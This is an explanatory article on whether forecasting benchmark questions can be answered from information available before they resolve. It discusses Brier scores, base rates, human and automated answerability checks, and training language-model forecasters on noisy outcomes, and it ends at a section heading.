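# Checking whether forecasting questions can be answered from the information available before they resolve

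## What does it mean for a forecasting question to be answerable before it resolves?

A forecasting question is answerable if the information available before it resolves supports a better forecast than the base rate, which is how often events of that kind usually turn out a given way. Researchers use sets of forecasting questions, called benchmarks, to measure how well a person or an AI system estimates the probability of outcomes that the forecaster does not yet know. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so many benchmarks use events that have already resolved and let the forecaster read only what was public by an earlier date, called the information cutoff. This approach relies on the earlier material being useful, but for some questions nothing available before the cutoff supports a better forecast than the base rate.

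In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) give large language models, the systems behind chatbots, 287 yes-or-no questions to answer as of July 1, 2026. One question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the first game of the American football season on September 9. Under its resolution criteria, the rules that determine the correct answer, a Seahawks win counts as Yes, including in overtime, and a loss or a tie counts as No. If the league postpones the game past that day, the question stays unresolved. The model can search about 20 million English news pages, all captured before July 1, and then gives its probability of Yes as a number between 0 and 1.

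That probability is usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), averaged over the questions. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base interest rate at 2.50% on July 16. Models with nothing to read extrapolated from a long run of holds and gave a hold a probability between 0.60 and 0.83. The bank raised the rate, so those forecasts score between 0.36 and 0.69. With articles about the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation, every model gave a hold a probability of 0.30 or lower, which scores 0.09 or better.

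The Brier score was first used for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain. The original scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by forecasting the base rate, 0.3, every time. This scores 0.42 on the original scale, or 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, and is the baseline that other forecasts should improve on.

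The base rate can be a hard baseline to beat. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests models on 500 questions from prediction platforms and reports that 15% of them resolved Yes. Someone who answered 15% to every question without reading any of them would get a Brier score of about 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

### Resolvable, answerable, nearly certain, settled

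A forecasting question is resolvable if someone can establish its true answer without ambiguity after the event, but research beforehand may not help a forecaster answer it. "Will this coin come up heads at noon?" is resolvable, yet no reading beforehand helps with it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the coin as an example of a bad question in its screening instructions, because a forecaster can do little except state the base rate. Its example of a good question is a contested election, where work on trends and polls should change the forecast. The price of bitcoin falls somewhere between the two, because once the forecaster has derived a probability from option prices, more research should not change it much.

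The same instructions warn about events that will definitely happen but whose outcome may not be published until after the resolution date. For a question like "Will the two foreign ministers meet in secret before June?", there might be plenty of evidence for a yes in May but still no way to check the answer in July. So a question can be answerable without being resolvable, and the reverse is also possible.

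The Bank of Korea question is answerable. The articles moved the models' forecasts a long way from what the run of holds suggested, though a hold was still possible. If every member of a central bank's committee has publicly promised to vote for a rise, the question "Will the central bank raise its rate next week?" is also answerable, but the outcome is almost certain. It makes a poor test because almost any forecaster who finds the promises will get it right. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats excessive predictability and insufficient information as separate faults. It drops events for which a prediction market already put the eventual outcome close to certain. It uses a different filter, based on the notion of "sufficient context" from research on question answering, to drop events that its news collection covers poorly.

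A question is settled once its answer has been published, which may be some time after the event it asks about. Wang and colleagues asked, as of July 1, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. The quarter had already ended, but the question was still open because the Office for National Statistics would not publish its figure until August 13. Asked on August 14, the same question could be answered by looking up the figure.

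The literature does not distinguish these properties by name. In *PROPHET*, Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) call a question "inferable" when the articles supplied with it contain sufficient information to substantiate the answer. Taken literally, this is a stricter requirement than improving on the base rate. In *ForecastQA*, Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) kept questions for which annotators judged an educated guess possible and a certain answer impossible, which is close to "answerable and not settled". But they test "answerability" by giving a model an article that reports the outcome. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) also uses "answerable" in this after-the-fact sense.

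### How much the evidence can be worth

The distinction between an answerable question and a nearly certain one has an exact form. Let $p_0$ be the base rate and $p^*$ the best probability that anyone could give from the record, in the sense that among many questions with equally strong evidence a share $p^*$ would resolve Yes. Let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 or 0. The expected Brier score of any forecast $q$, on the 0-to-1 scale, is then

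$$E[(q-Y)^2] = E[(q-p^*)^2 + 2(q-p^*)(p^*-Y) + (p^*-Y)^2]$$

$$= (q-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*).$$

The middle term drops out because $Y$ averages $p^*$, and the last term is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. A forecaster who says $p^*$ still expects to lose $p^*(1-p^*)$, the unavoidable error. A forecaster who says $p_0$ expects to lose an additional $(p^*-p_0)^2$, which is how much the evidence improves on the base rate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the same decomposition for a set of forecasts, with an irreducible residual, a calibration error and a cross term that vanishes.

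Three invented cases show how the two quantities can differ. The merger question is whether a regulator will block a deal. Suppose regulators block one such deal in ten, but this regulator has sued, and some hearings have favored the regulator and others the companies.

| Question | Base rate | Best probability from the record | Expected score of the base rate | Unavoidable error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
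| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Contested merger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Well-signalled rate decision | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The merger and coin questions end at the same forecast with the same unavoidable error, but only the merger question is answerable. Its evidence is worth 0.16, nearly as much as in the rate decision, even though the outcome is still a toss-up after all the evidence is considered. A test that required confident forecasts would reject both questions.

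The result of one question also reveals little. If the regulator blocks the merger, the base-rate forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81. If the deal goes through, it scores 0.01. The informed forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the person who read nothing gets the better score half the time. Levy (2025) describes the same problem with training models on outcomes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, where a model that correctly gives a six on a fair die a probability of 1/6 never gets the maximum reward. The gain from being informed is an average, so it becomes visible only over many questions.

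The die example also shows why a constant forecast of 50% is the wrong baseline. A forecast of 1/6 has an expected score of about 0.14, well below the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but all of that advantage comes from knowing how dice behave in general. The question is still not answerable, because there is no evidence about this particular roll.

The choice of base rate also affects how much the evidence is worth. The evidence in the example is worth 0.16 when measured against the base rate for all mergers, but nothing when measured against the rate for mergers that a regulator has already sued to block, which might well be near 0.5. The forecaster knows exactly as much in both cases, but in the second the lawsuit is part of the definition of "events of the same kind" and no longer counts as evidence. A claim that a question is answerable therefore needs to state its base rate, and a narrower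 class of events leaves less for the articles to add.

If $p_0$ is the overall rate of Yes answers in a benchmark, forecasting $p_0$ on every question scores $p_0(1-p_0)$, which equals the average unavoidable error plus the average gain. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a parallel example for forecasts of a numerical quantity. A forecaster with no information has an expected loss equal to the full uncertainty, a more realistic informed forecaster has half that loss, and a perfect forecaster has none.

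Unlike the physical chance of a die roll, $p^*$ depends on the information available. British growth for the second quarter was already a fact on July 1, so the error was unavoidable only for people without the figures. $p^*$ is still hard to find because nobody observes it directly. Levy uses prices on busy prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, as the best available stand-in.

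A well-informed consensus can be wrong. Wang and colleagues asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Models gave this a probability between 0.72 and 0.99, whether or not they could search. The industry forecasts they found were well above the threshold, but the film took $43.1 million, below every published forecast. The available information may have supported a high probability, with the unlikely outcome happening anyway, or a better reader might have put more weight on the few bearish forecasts, which the models dismissed as tail risk. We can't tell which from one opening weekend.

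### Another date, other articles, another forecaster

Since $p^*$ depends on the record, it changes whenever the record does, even if the question's wording stays the same. The simplest example is a later forecast date, which allows more news into the record. Ye and colleagues had 12 models forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket on a fixed series of dates, with a news collection that grew as the dates advanced. The models' mean Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without search tools it stayed near 0.769, so later dates alone did not make the questions easier. Between one forecast and the next, the score fell by an average of 0.071 when the models had recorded the most new evidence and 0.007 when they had recorded the least. The researchers had already screened these events for adequate coverage,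 and scores might improve less over time on an unscreened set.

Tao and colleagues also found that forecasting got easier as resolution approached and that early forecasts remained hard, but they knew the true answer when they selected the articles they supplied.

Two collections with the same cutoff can differ almost as much. Jin and colleagues gave graduate students 150 questions from their benchmark. The students' majority vote was right 71.2% of the time with ten articles that a search program had picked for each question, and 79.4% of the time with Google Search limited to the period before the cutoff. The students answered after the events had happened, so their knowledge of the outcomes may have affected some answers, although they could skip questions whose outcomes they could not disregard (they skipped 28.3% on average). Still, a question that seems unanswerable from ten articles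 may be answerable from the wider record. Tao and colleagues likewise describe the questions that fail their own test as needing information beyond the news supplied.

Document collections have different gaps in different subjects. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on an index that gives a constant forecast of 50% a score of 50 and perfect forecasts a score of 100. In technology, health and culture, searching a news archive raised the models' average by 1.7 to 3.5 points, and adding screened web search brought the total gain to between 4.0 and 6.3 points. In finance and economics, adding web search brought no further gain. They suggest that questions about a drug approval or a film opening often depend on company and regulator pages, which a news archive may not hold, while the press covers scheduled economic releases closely. This explanation is plausible but not established, because each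 of the three domains that improved had only 16 to 27 questions and the 95% intervals around the difference all include zero.

Forecasters also draw on what they already know. With no articles at all, five models that Tao and colleagues tested scored between 18.57 and 24.28 on a Brier scale multiplied by 100, where a constant 50% scores 25. Some of that spread could come from outcomes that were in the models' training data. Wang and colleagues' questions postdate the stated or estimated training cutoffs of their main models, and the scores still vary. Converted to the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the best model without articles, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 0.20 and the weakest about 0.25, while a constant forecast at the benchmark's actual rate of Yes answers, 62%, would have scored 0.24. Claude Opus 5.5 also had the latest stated training cutoff, June 2026, only weeks before the forecast date.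 Searching then raised its score by 2.4 index points, compared with 5.8 for Kimi K3, which had started lower. Part of that difference comes from how much each model read, since Claude Opus 5.5 opened less than one page per question and Kimi K3 nearly seven. But a model already trained on the spring's news also gains less from searching an archive of it, so the same articles can help one forecaster much more than another.

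## What goes wrong when a benchmark contains questions that the evidence cannot answer?

A benchmark scores an unanswerable question like any other, although no amount of research could have improved the forecast. Tao and colleagues built PROPHET because they thought earlier benchmarks did not screen for such questions. They point out that in ordinary question answering the supplied documents definitely contain the answer, whereas news from before an event may hold only part of what a forecast needs. They criticize three benchmarks from 2024, including ForecastBench, for pairing real-world questions with earlier news without checking that the news could support an answer.

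The criticism that earlier benchmarks did not check whether their questions could be answered does not apply to ForecastQA, whose annotators judged in 2020 whether an educated guess was possible. It also applies less clearly to ForecastBench. As Wang and colleagues note, that benchmark asks about events still to come, so a forecaster can search the live web and need not rely on a fixed set of articles. The harm from skipping the check depends on how many questions are unanswerable, and PROPHET's figures vary widely. In its first version, 53 of 152 questions (35%) failed a test based on the estimated effect of each article, compared with 43 of 655 (7%) in the 2026 revision.

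### Why a low score is hard to diagnose

A poor score doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a regulator will block a merger, and the regulator blocks it. The forecast scores 0.81 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. The search program may have missed an article about the regulator's lawsuit, or the model may have read the article and given it too little weight. Perhaps nobody had published any sign of trouble, or the evidence did support 10% and the unlikely outcome happened. Depending on the cause, the remedy might be better search, a better model, a different question or nothing at all. Tao and colleagues call retrieval and reasoning "entangled" abilities because the score doesn't separate them, and missing evidence adds another possible cause.

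*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the causes of forecasting errors on real mergers. GPT-5 sorted the 100 worst errors of a version of GPT-4o trained for the task. It attributed 60 to missing, outdated or incorrect information in the material the model received. It attributed another 20 to the model underweighting a fact it had been given, 17 to the model identifying the right risks but choosing the wrong probability, and only 3 to an outside shock that nobody could plausibly have anticipated.

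Those figures suggest that few of the failures were unforeseeable. But in the group of 60, the missing fact may have been public, in which case whoever gathered the material is at fault, or not yet published, in which case the question may have been unanswerable. The 100 were also chosen for having the largest errors, which depend on the outcome, so they probably include some reasonable forecasts that were unlucky. It is also easy to name a missing fact once the result is known.

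*Dr-CiK* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a forecast, avoids this problem by recording which documents support each target, a record that questions taken from the news don't come with. One test measures how many of those documents the agent finds, and another measures how well the forecaster uses controlled evidence.

In *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent collects evidence up to a question's resolution date and reconstructs the events that led to the outcome. Forecasters get credit for having identified the five most important ones. When the forecast date was halfway through a question's life, models that searched and drew up their own chain of events were right 64.4% of the time and identified 9.8% of the key events. When it was one day before resolution, the figures were 74.7% and 14.4%. The low share of key events may partly reflect poor reasoning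 and strict matching rules. But the list can also include events that happened after the forecast date, which no article could have reported by then, so a measure meant to isolate reasoning is also affected by missing evidence.

Persistent failure doesn't show that a question is unanswerable either. On 76 of Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search, and on 28 of them no model beat it. The researchers traced such failures to three errors. Models preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, applied correct evidence to the wrong case, or followed a public consensus that proved wrong. The first two are mistakes in reading, so a better reader might have done well on the same evidence. Only in the third case might the available evidence itself have pointed to the wrong answer.

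*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with 104 Polymarket questions, selected because the market price was between 30% and 70% at the information cutoff. The best model scored 0.274 on the 0-to-1 scale, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Someone who saw only the models' scores might conclude that there was no useful evidence to find. The market price scored 0.232, which suggests that traders knew something useful, but this is not conclusive because always answering with the base rate might have done as well. If only 36% of the questions resolved Yes, answering 36% every time would have scored 0.230.

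### How unanswerable questions blur a comparison

Even if nobody wants to diagnose individual errors, unanswerable questions make it harder to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose forecaster A beats forecaster B by an average of $\Delta = 0.04$ on answerable questions, on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, and neither has an advantage on the rest. If a share $u$ of the benchmark is unanswerable, the expected gap over the whole benchmark is

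$$(1-u)\Delta.$$

At $u = 0.4$, a true gap of 0.04 shrinks to 0.024.

The number of questions needed to detect a gap is proportional to the variance of the per-question difference between the two forecasters, divided by the square of the gap. Let that variance be $\sigma^2$ on answerable questions. If A and B give identical forecasts on the unanswerable ones, for instance because both state the base rate, the difference there is always zero. The overall variance falls to about $(1-u)\sigma^2$, and the number of questions needed grows by a factor of

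$$\frac{1-u}{(1-u)^2} = \frac{1}{1-u},$$

or about 1.7 at $u = 0.4$. If their forecasts on the unanswerable questions differ by noise as large as elsewhere, the variance stays at $\sigma^2$ and the factor is $1/(1-u)^2$, or about 2.8.

In this invented example, the per-question difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

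| Benchmark | Expected gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answerable | 0.04 | about 200 |
| 40% unanswerable, identical forecasts on those | 0.024 | about 330 |
| 40% unanswerable, equally noisy forecasts on those | 0.024 | about 550 |

In the second row, the unanswerable questions only waste effort, since the benchmark still needs the same 200 answerable ones. In the third row, they make the comparison less precise, and deleting them would improve it even though fewer questions remained. PROPHET's two versions show how much the required number of questions depends on $u$. If every question that failed PROPHET's test were unanswerable, the first version would need up to 2.4 times as many questions as a benchmark without unanswerable ones, and the revision would need at most 1.15 times as many.

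Unanswerable questions also change absolute scores. A model that scores 0.15 on answerable questions will score about 0.19 on a benchmark where 40% of the questions are coin tosses, even if it correctly assigns each of those a 50% probability. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of questions. They see the main purpose of a public benchmark as ranking models, and some flaws may leave the ranking intact.

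That reassurance fails if the forecasters react differently to a lack of evidence. Suppose A is still 0.04 better on answerable questions, but on unanswerable ones it reads meaning into irrelevant articles and misses the base rate by 0.25, while B forecasts the base rate. Each miss adds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ to A's expected squared error. If 40% of the questions are unanswerable, A's advantage on the answerable ones lowers its average error relative to B's by $0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.024$, but its misses on the rest raise it by $0.4 \times 0.0625 = 0.025$, so B scores slightly better overall.

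### Learning from chance outcomes

Researchers also use resolved questions to train forecasters. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that earn more than the group's average reward. As with the die roll, a single outcome can by chance reward a wrong forecast more than the correct one, and training then makes the wrong forecast more likely. These errors should average out only over many similar questions.

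Levy measured the effect with school arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Levy trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, in three ways on word problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first version, the reward was higher the closer the model's answer was to the true one. In the second, Levy treated each true answer as a probability and replaced it with a random draw, so an answer of 40 became 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. In the third, the reward depended only on whether the model wrote its answer in the required format. Levy then checked how often each model gave the original answer.

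Training on the true answers gave about 75% correct, and rewarding only the format gave about 67.5%. Training on random draws averaged about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concludes that the noise was usually harmful. The model trained on random draws clearly failed to learn what it could have learned from the true answers, since it scored four standard deviations lower. The evidence that random draws were worse than rewarding only the format is much weaker, because that difference is only one standard deviation.

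Every problem in this experiment was answerable, since the model could calculate the exact probability. The noise came entirely from drawing the outcome at random, so removing unanswerable questions from a training set would not remove this kind of noise. A contested merger with a well-supported probability of 50% produces as random a reward as a coin toss. But repeated training on mergers can at least teach a model which signs help predict the outcome, whereas coin tosses can teach it only the base rate.

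Levy also trained models on real outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and letting the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noisy rewards at that scale of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based only on outcomes vary widely and may encourage models to state base rates. Levy had more success rewarding models for matching Polymarket prices.

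The training method may be part of the problem. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a Yes. Standard GRPO drove forecasts to 1% or 99% because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Once most forecasts are above 50%, a No outcome spreads the rewards more widely than a Yes does, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Without the division, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.239 to 0.002. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a forecaster on real events by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

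In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that the experiments kept the faulty step and that this weakens the results based on outcomes. The faulty step may not explain all of those results, because the fault that Bereket and Leskovec found makes forecasts too extreme, whereas the forecasts from Levy's models moved to 50%.

Larger training sets have produced better results. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 on the 0-to-1 scale after training on 100,000 questions, well ahead of much larger models. Afifi and colleagues used only about 2,100 resolved questions and still reduced their model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Training also reduced the model's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. But its Brier score of 0.254 was only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 and no better than always predicting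 50%. Outcome rewards clearly taught the model some restraint, but there is less sign that it learned to extract much from the evidence.

An alternative is to reward the research itself. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 forecasts on 30 open Polymarket questions. Forecasts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without, although 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They therefore had another model, which didn't see the outcome, grade the search, the use of evidence and the changes in probability. Their rules allow a forecast to stay unchanged when further research gives no reason to revise it, so a model can get a good reward on an unanswerable question without being lucky. Their best model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, against 0.153 for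 the best untrained competitor and 0.134 for the market. Grading the research was not enough by itself, because one of their two training methods made the model worse when each forecast received a single grade instead of one for each stage of the research.

### The case for keeping unanswerable questions

Someone who consults a forecaster does not know in advance whether the evidence is any good. Paleka and colleagues note that Manifold hosts many personal questions, such as "Will I go to the gym today?", for which a stranger will rarely find any evidence in the news. Tao and colleagues discarded personal questions before applying their test. That makes sense for a test of reading news, but the remaining questions are a weaker guide to how a model will behave when people ask it whatever they like.

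Unanswerable questions are also the clearest test of whether a forecaster stays at the base rate when it has learned nothing. If a kind of event happens 10% of the time and there is no further evidence, a forecaster that says 40% because it has read five loosely related articles has a fault its users should know about. A benchmark with only answerable questions could miss this fault. This is a strong reason to keep unanswerable questions when measuring calibration, provided there are enough of them to compare the forecasts with how often the events happened.

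However, judging forecasters by calibration alone can reward them for ignoring evidence. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true instead of one in ten. Yet the second set of forecasts is more useful and has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 on the 0-to-1 scale. Levy's models that answered 50% to every question would also look perfectly calibrated on any set of questions that resolved Yes half the time.

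The argument for keeping unanswerable questions fails when the benchmark is meant to measure search or reasoning. A forecaster that opens no articles and one that reads a hundred and correctly finds none of them useful will both state the base rate and get the same score. Such questions can show that a model overreacts to what it reads, but not whether it would find and use good evidence when it exists. Averaging them with answerable questions hides both abilities. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal them, but someone would have to identify the unanswerable questions and settle on a base rate for each, which is hard for a question as specific as a stranger's trip to the gym.

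## How have human annotators checked answerability?

For ForecastQA, Jin and colleagues gave crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) news articles from 2019. The workers wrote questions about events in the articles as if those events had not happened yet. A forecaster may read only articles published before a question's timestamp, which excludes the article that reported the outcome.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Temporal Complex Events with Large Language Models?*, later adapted these instructions so that a language model could write the questions. In their version, a question must be "guessable, but not answerable until" the day the article appeared. One example they took from ForecastQA asks who will visit Pittsburgh in April 2019 for a first 2020 campaign rally. Someone following the campaign could have guessed the answer, Joe Biden, without being sure.

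Three annotators checked whether earlier articles made an educated guess at each ForecastQA question possible without making the answer certain. A question would fail if it asked about a decision announced the week before, or if nothing relevant had been published. The check removed 31% of the questions, but this figure covers both kinds of failure, so it is not an estimate of how many were unanswerable. The number of questions left is slightly unclear because Jin and colleagues give two counts after filtering, 5,704 and 4,513, which add up to 10,217, but the final benchmark has 10,392 questions.

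"Educated guess" is a loose standard, and a guess based only on how such things usually turn out might seem to meet it. Another ForecastQA question is what the singer Belinda Carlisle will want to be by September 2019. The answer is a travel agent, and it is hard to imagine an earlier article that would have suggested this.

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found that a high percentage of ForecastQA's questions were nonsensical or ambiguous, but they give no figure. They attribute this to the workers' lack of forecasting experience. One of their examples is "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" A question this vague could pass both parts of the check, since anyone could guess No without being certain. Zou and colleagues took their own 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments, where experienced forecasters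 write them with detailed resolution criteria. That makes the questions easier to resolve, but it doesn't ensure that there is evidence for an answer beforehand.

### What people could do with the evidence

In ForecastQA's human test, the graduate students' majority vote was 8.2 percentage points more accurate with web search than with ten retrieved articles, or about 12 of the 150 questions. If the two results came from separate samples of 150 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, so chance could explain it. Comparing answers to the same questions usually gives a smaller margin of error.

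Taken at face value, the gap means that for at least one question in twelve, useful evidence existed but was not among the ten articles. The annotators who filtered the questions judged them against earlier articles in general, so a question could pass their check and still be given to a forecaster with ten useless articles.

Even with web search, the students' majority answer was right only 79.4% of the time. Some of the questions they missed may have been unanswerable, but well-founded forecasts also fail sometimes, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. It also doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because that would require knowing how often people were right with nothing to read. The nearest figure is for BERT, a language model released in 2018, which scored 54.7% from the question alone. People would probably score higher, because they know far more about the world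 than BERT did.

### Reading the answer in the hidden article

The BERT figure is from what Jin and colleagues call an answerability study. The model's accuracy rose to 76.9% when they gave it the hidden article along with the question, and to 84.4% when they gave it only the sentence containing the evidence instead of the whole article.

These results show that the questions match their articles, because a model can often find the answer there. Some of the remaining errors come from poor reading, since accuracy improved when the researchers picked out the right sentence. But a question can pass this test even if nobody could have foreseen the answer. For example, a model that reads Sunday's newspaper can report which lottery number won on Saturday. The study therefore shows that someone can establish the answer afterwards, which is closer to what makes a question resolvable than to what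 makes it answerable. *Are LLMs Prescient?* includes a similar test with newer models.

Jin and colleagues' best forecasting model, given only earlier articles, scored 61.0%. That is much closer to BERT's score with the question alone than to its score with the hidden article. The earlier articles may have contained little useful evidence, or the model may have made poor use of them. The students' higher accuracy suggests that the model's poor use of the articles was at least part of the problem, unless the students were remembering outcomes.

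### Hindsight

ForecastQA's questions come from published articles, so people can check them only after the outcome is public. For this reason, the seven students in the human test skipped more than a quarter of the questions. If all seven saw every question, each question received about five votes on average.

Skipping questions with known outcomes is a safeguard only if annotators notice that they know the outcome. Someone who vaguely remembers that a merger collapsed may mistake that memory for a judgment about the evidence, which would make the question look more answerable than it was. Skipping could also make questions look less answerable overall. People are most likely to remember widely covered events, which also tend to have the most earlier coverage, so the best-documented questions may have received the fewest votes.

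Hindsight is harder to detect in the two-sided check because a reviewer's opinion about whether an educated guess was possible can't be compared with a correct answer. Before *Moana* opened, almost all the evidence pointed to a large opening weekend. A reviewer who knows that the film fell short can point to the few low forecasts and conclude that an educated guess was possible. If the film had done well, the same reviewer might have rejected the question as too obvious. The check should be outcome-blind, meaning that it does not use the true answer, but hindsight can unintentionally make it partly outcome-aware.

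Zou and colleagues call ForecastQA's human test unrealistic because it was retrospective. They compare their models with forecasts that tournament participants made before the outcomes were known. *ForecastBench* (2024) also avoids hindsight by asking people about events that have not yet happened. In that study, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record on geopolitical questions) each received 20 questions from a set of 200.

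These participants made forecasts and did not rate the evidence, so their errors are only indirect signs of whether a question was answerable. The public had one hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, so a poor forecast from them is weak evidence of what a longer search would have found. The superforecasters had nine days, but each question received only about eight forecasts.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) eliminates hindsight by asking about simulated worlds. In a pilot, ten people read reports on two such worlds and answered 24 questions about cities, technology and treasuries by assigning probabilities to five ranges. Individuals had an average error of 0.171 and their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, both worse than the 0.152 from giving every range the same probability. The paper notes that the pilot was small and the task demanding for members of the public, so the reports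 may still have contained evidence that the participants could not use.

### Expertise and cost

The best evidence that people can tell in advance what is predictable comes from laboratory science. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built 405 tasks about the results of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts described each experiment and collected relevant background from earlier research. Other experts then predicted the results and rated how feasible it was to predict them without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable.

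The top group must have been small, because the experts' overall accuracy was only about 20%. If every answer had belonged to one of the two extreme groups, only one in five could have been in the group with 80% accuracy. The ratings also depend on both what the evidence supports and what the particular expert knows. A low rating might mean that nobody could predict the result, or only that the task needed a different specialist.

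Experts may also overrate how useful their evidence will be to others. The background they selected as essential raised language models' accuracy by only about 3 points on average.

The whole process cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per task. These figures include writing the tasks as well as reviewing them, so checking existing questions would be cheaper. But at the same rate, a benchmark the size of ForecastQA would take about 190,000 hours.

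Benchmark builders with smaller budgets may use experts for narrower checks. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, professional forecasters rated 149 questions, mainly on whether they could be resolved, and accepted 112. (The paper prints 122, but its reported 75.2% matches 112.) Another expert worked out the answers to 100 questions by hand and found three that should be thrown out, only one of which the automated system had caught. Neither check mainly tested whether enough evidence was available before the questions resolved.

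### Do annotators agree?

Averaging annotators' ratings helps only if they are judging the same thing. For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, four people rated 60 questions on seven criteria, one of which was that nobody could have answered the question definitively before its source article appeared. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 for whether a question was objective, but only 0.02 for whether it was unanswerable before publication, the lowest of the seven.

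Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every question gets the same rating. It was only 0.11 for whether the answers were correct, even though the group's consensus matched a language model's ratings on 97% of the questions. A kappa of 0.02 therefore does not prove that the annotators were guessing, but it is not evidence that one person's verdict would predict another's. The criterion also covered only the part of ForecastQA's check about certainty. Nobody rated whether an educated guess was possible, which seems to require more judgment.

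Zhang and colleagues kept ForecastQA's two-sided check but replaced the three annotators with three rounds of GPT-3.5. Three postgraduate students then reviewed 24 of the forecasting questions that had passed. They judged whether articles from the final day supported the answer while earlier ones left it uncertain. The question failed in 22% of their judgments.

The students also answered the questions using only the earlier articles. They picked the right one of four options 75% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In nearly all cases, they said they needed the articles to answer with confidence. Testing people this way is more informative than asking whether they think an answer could be guessed, because it shows how they used the evidence. However, 24 questions is a small sample, and GPT-3.5 scored 54% without the articles, perhaps because it had memorized some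 of the news or because some wrong options were easy to rule out.

Checking answerability is hard partly because annotators have to establish that something is missing. *NeoQA* (2025) tests whether questions can be answered from news stories that were invented so that nobody could already know the answers. In early trials, annotators found the unanswerable questions particularly hard, because they had to find the relevant passages and notice small mismatches in detailed articles. For those questions, the researchers replaced the full articles with two relevant sentences. They also gave annotators a language model's explanation for each possible answer.

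Those annotators only had to decide whether a short text contained an answer. An annotator who rejects a forecasting question for lack of evidence has to conclude that nothing in months of news would have improved the forecast. One good article can show that an educated guess was possible, but an annotator who finds nothing may just have looked in the wrong place. A specialist would know better where to look, but a benchmark that covers elections, drug approvals and film openings would need many specialists.

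Tao and colleagues give this lack of expertise across so many fields as a reason for calculating a score instead of relying on people. They argue that even someone who could see everything that led to the outcome would find it hard to judge whether a question was answerable.

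## Can answerability be calculated from the effect of each news article?

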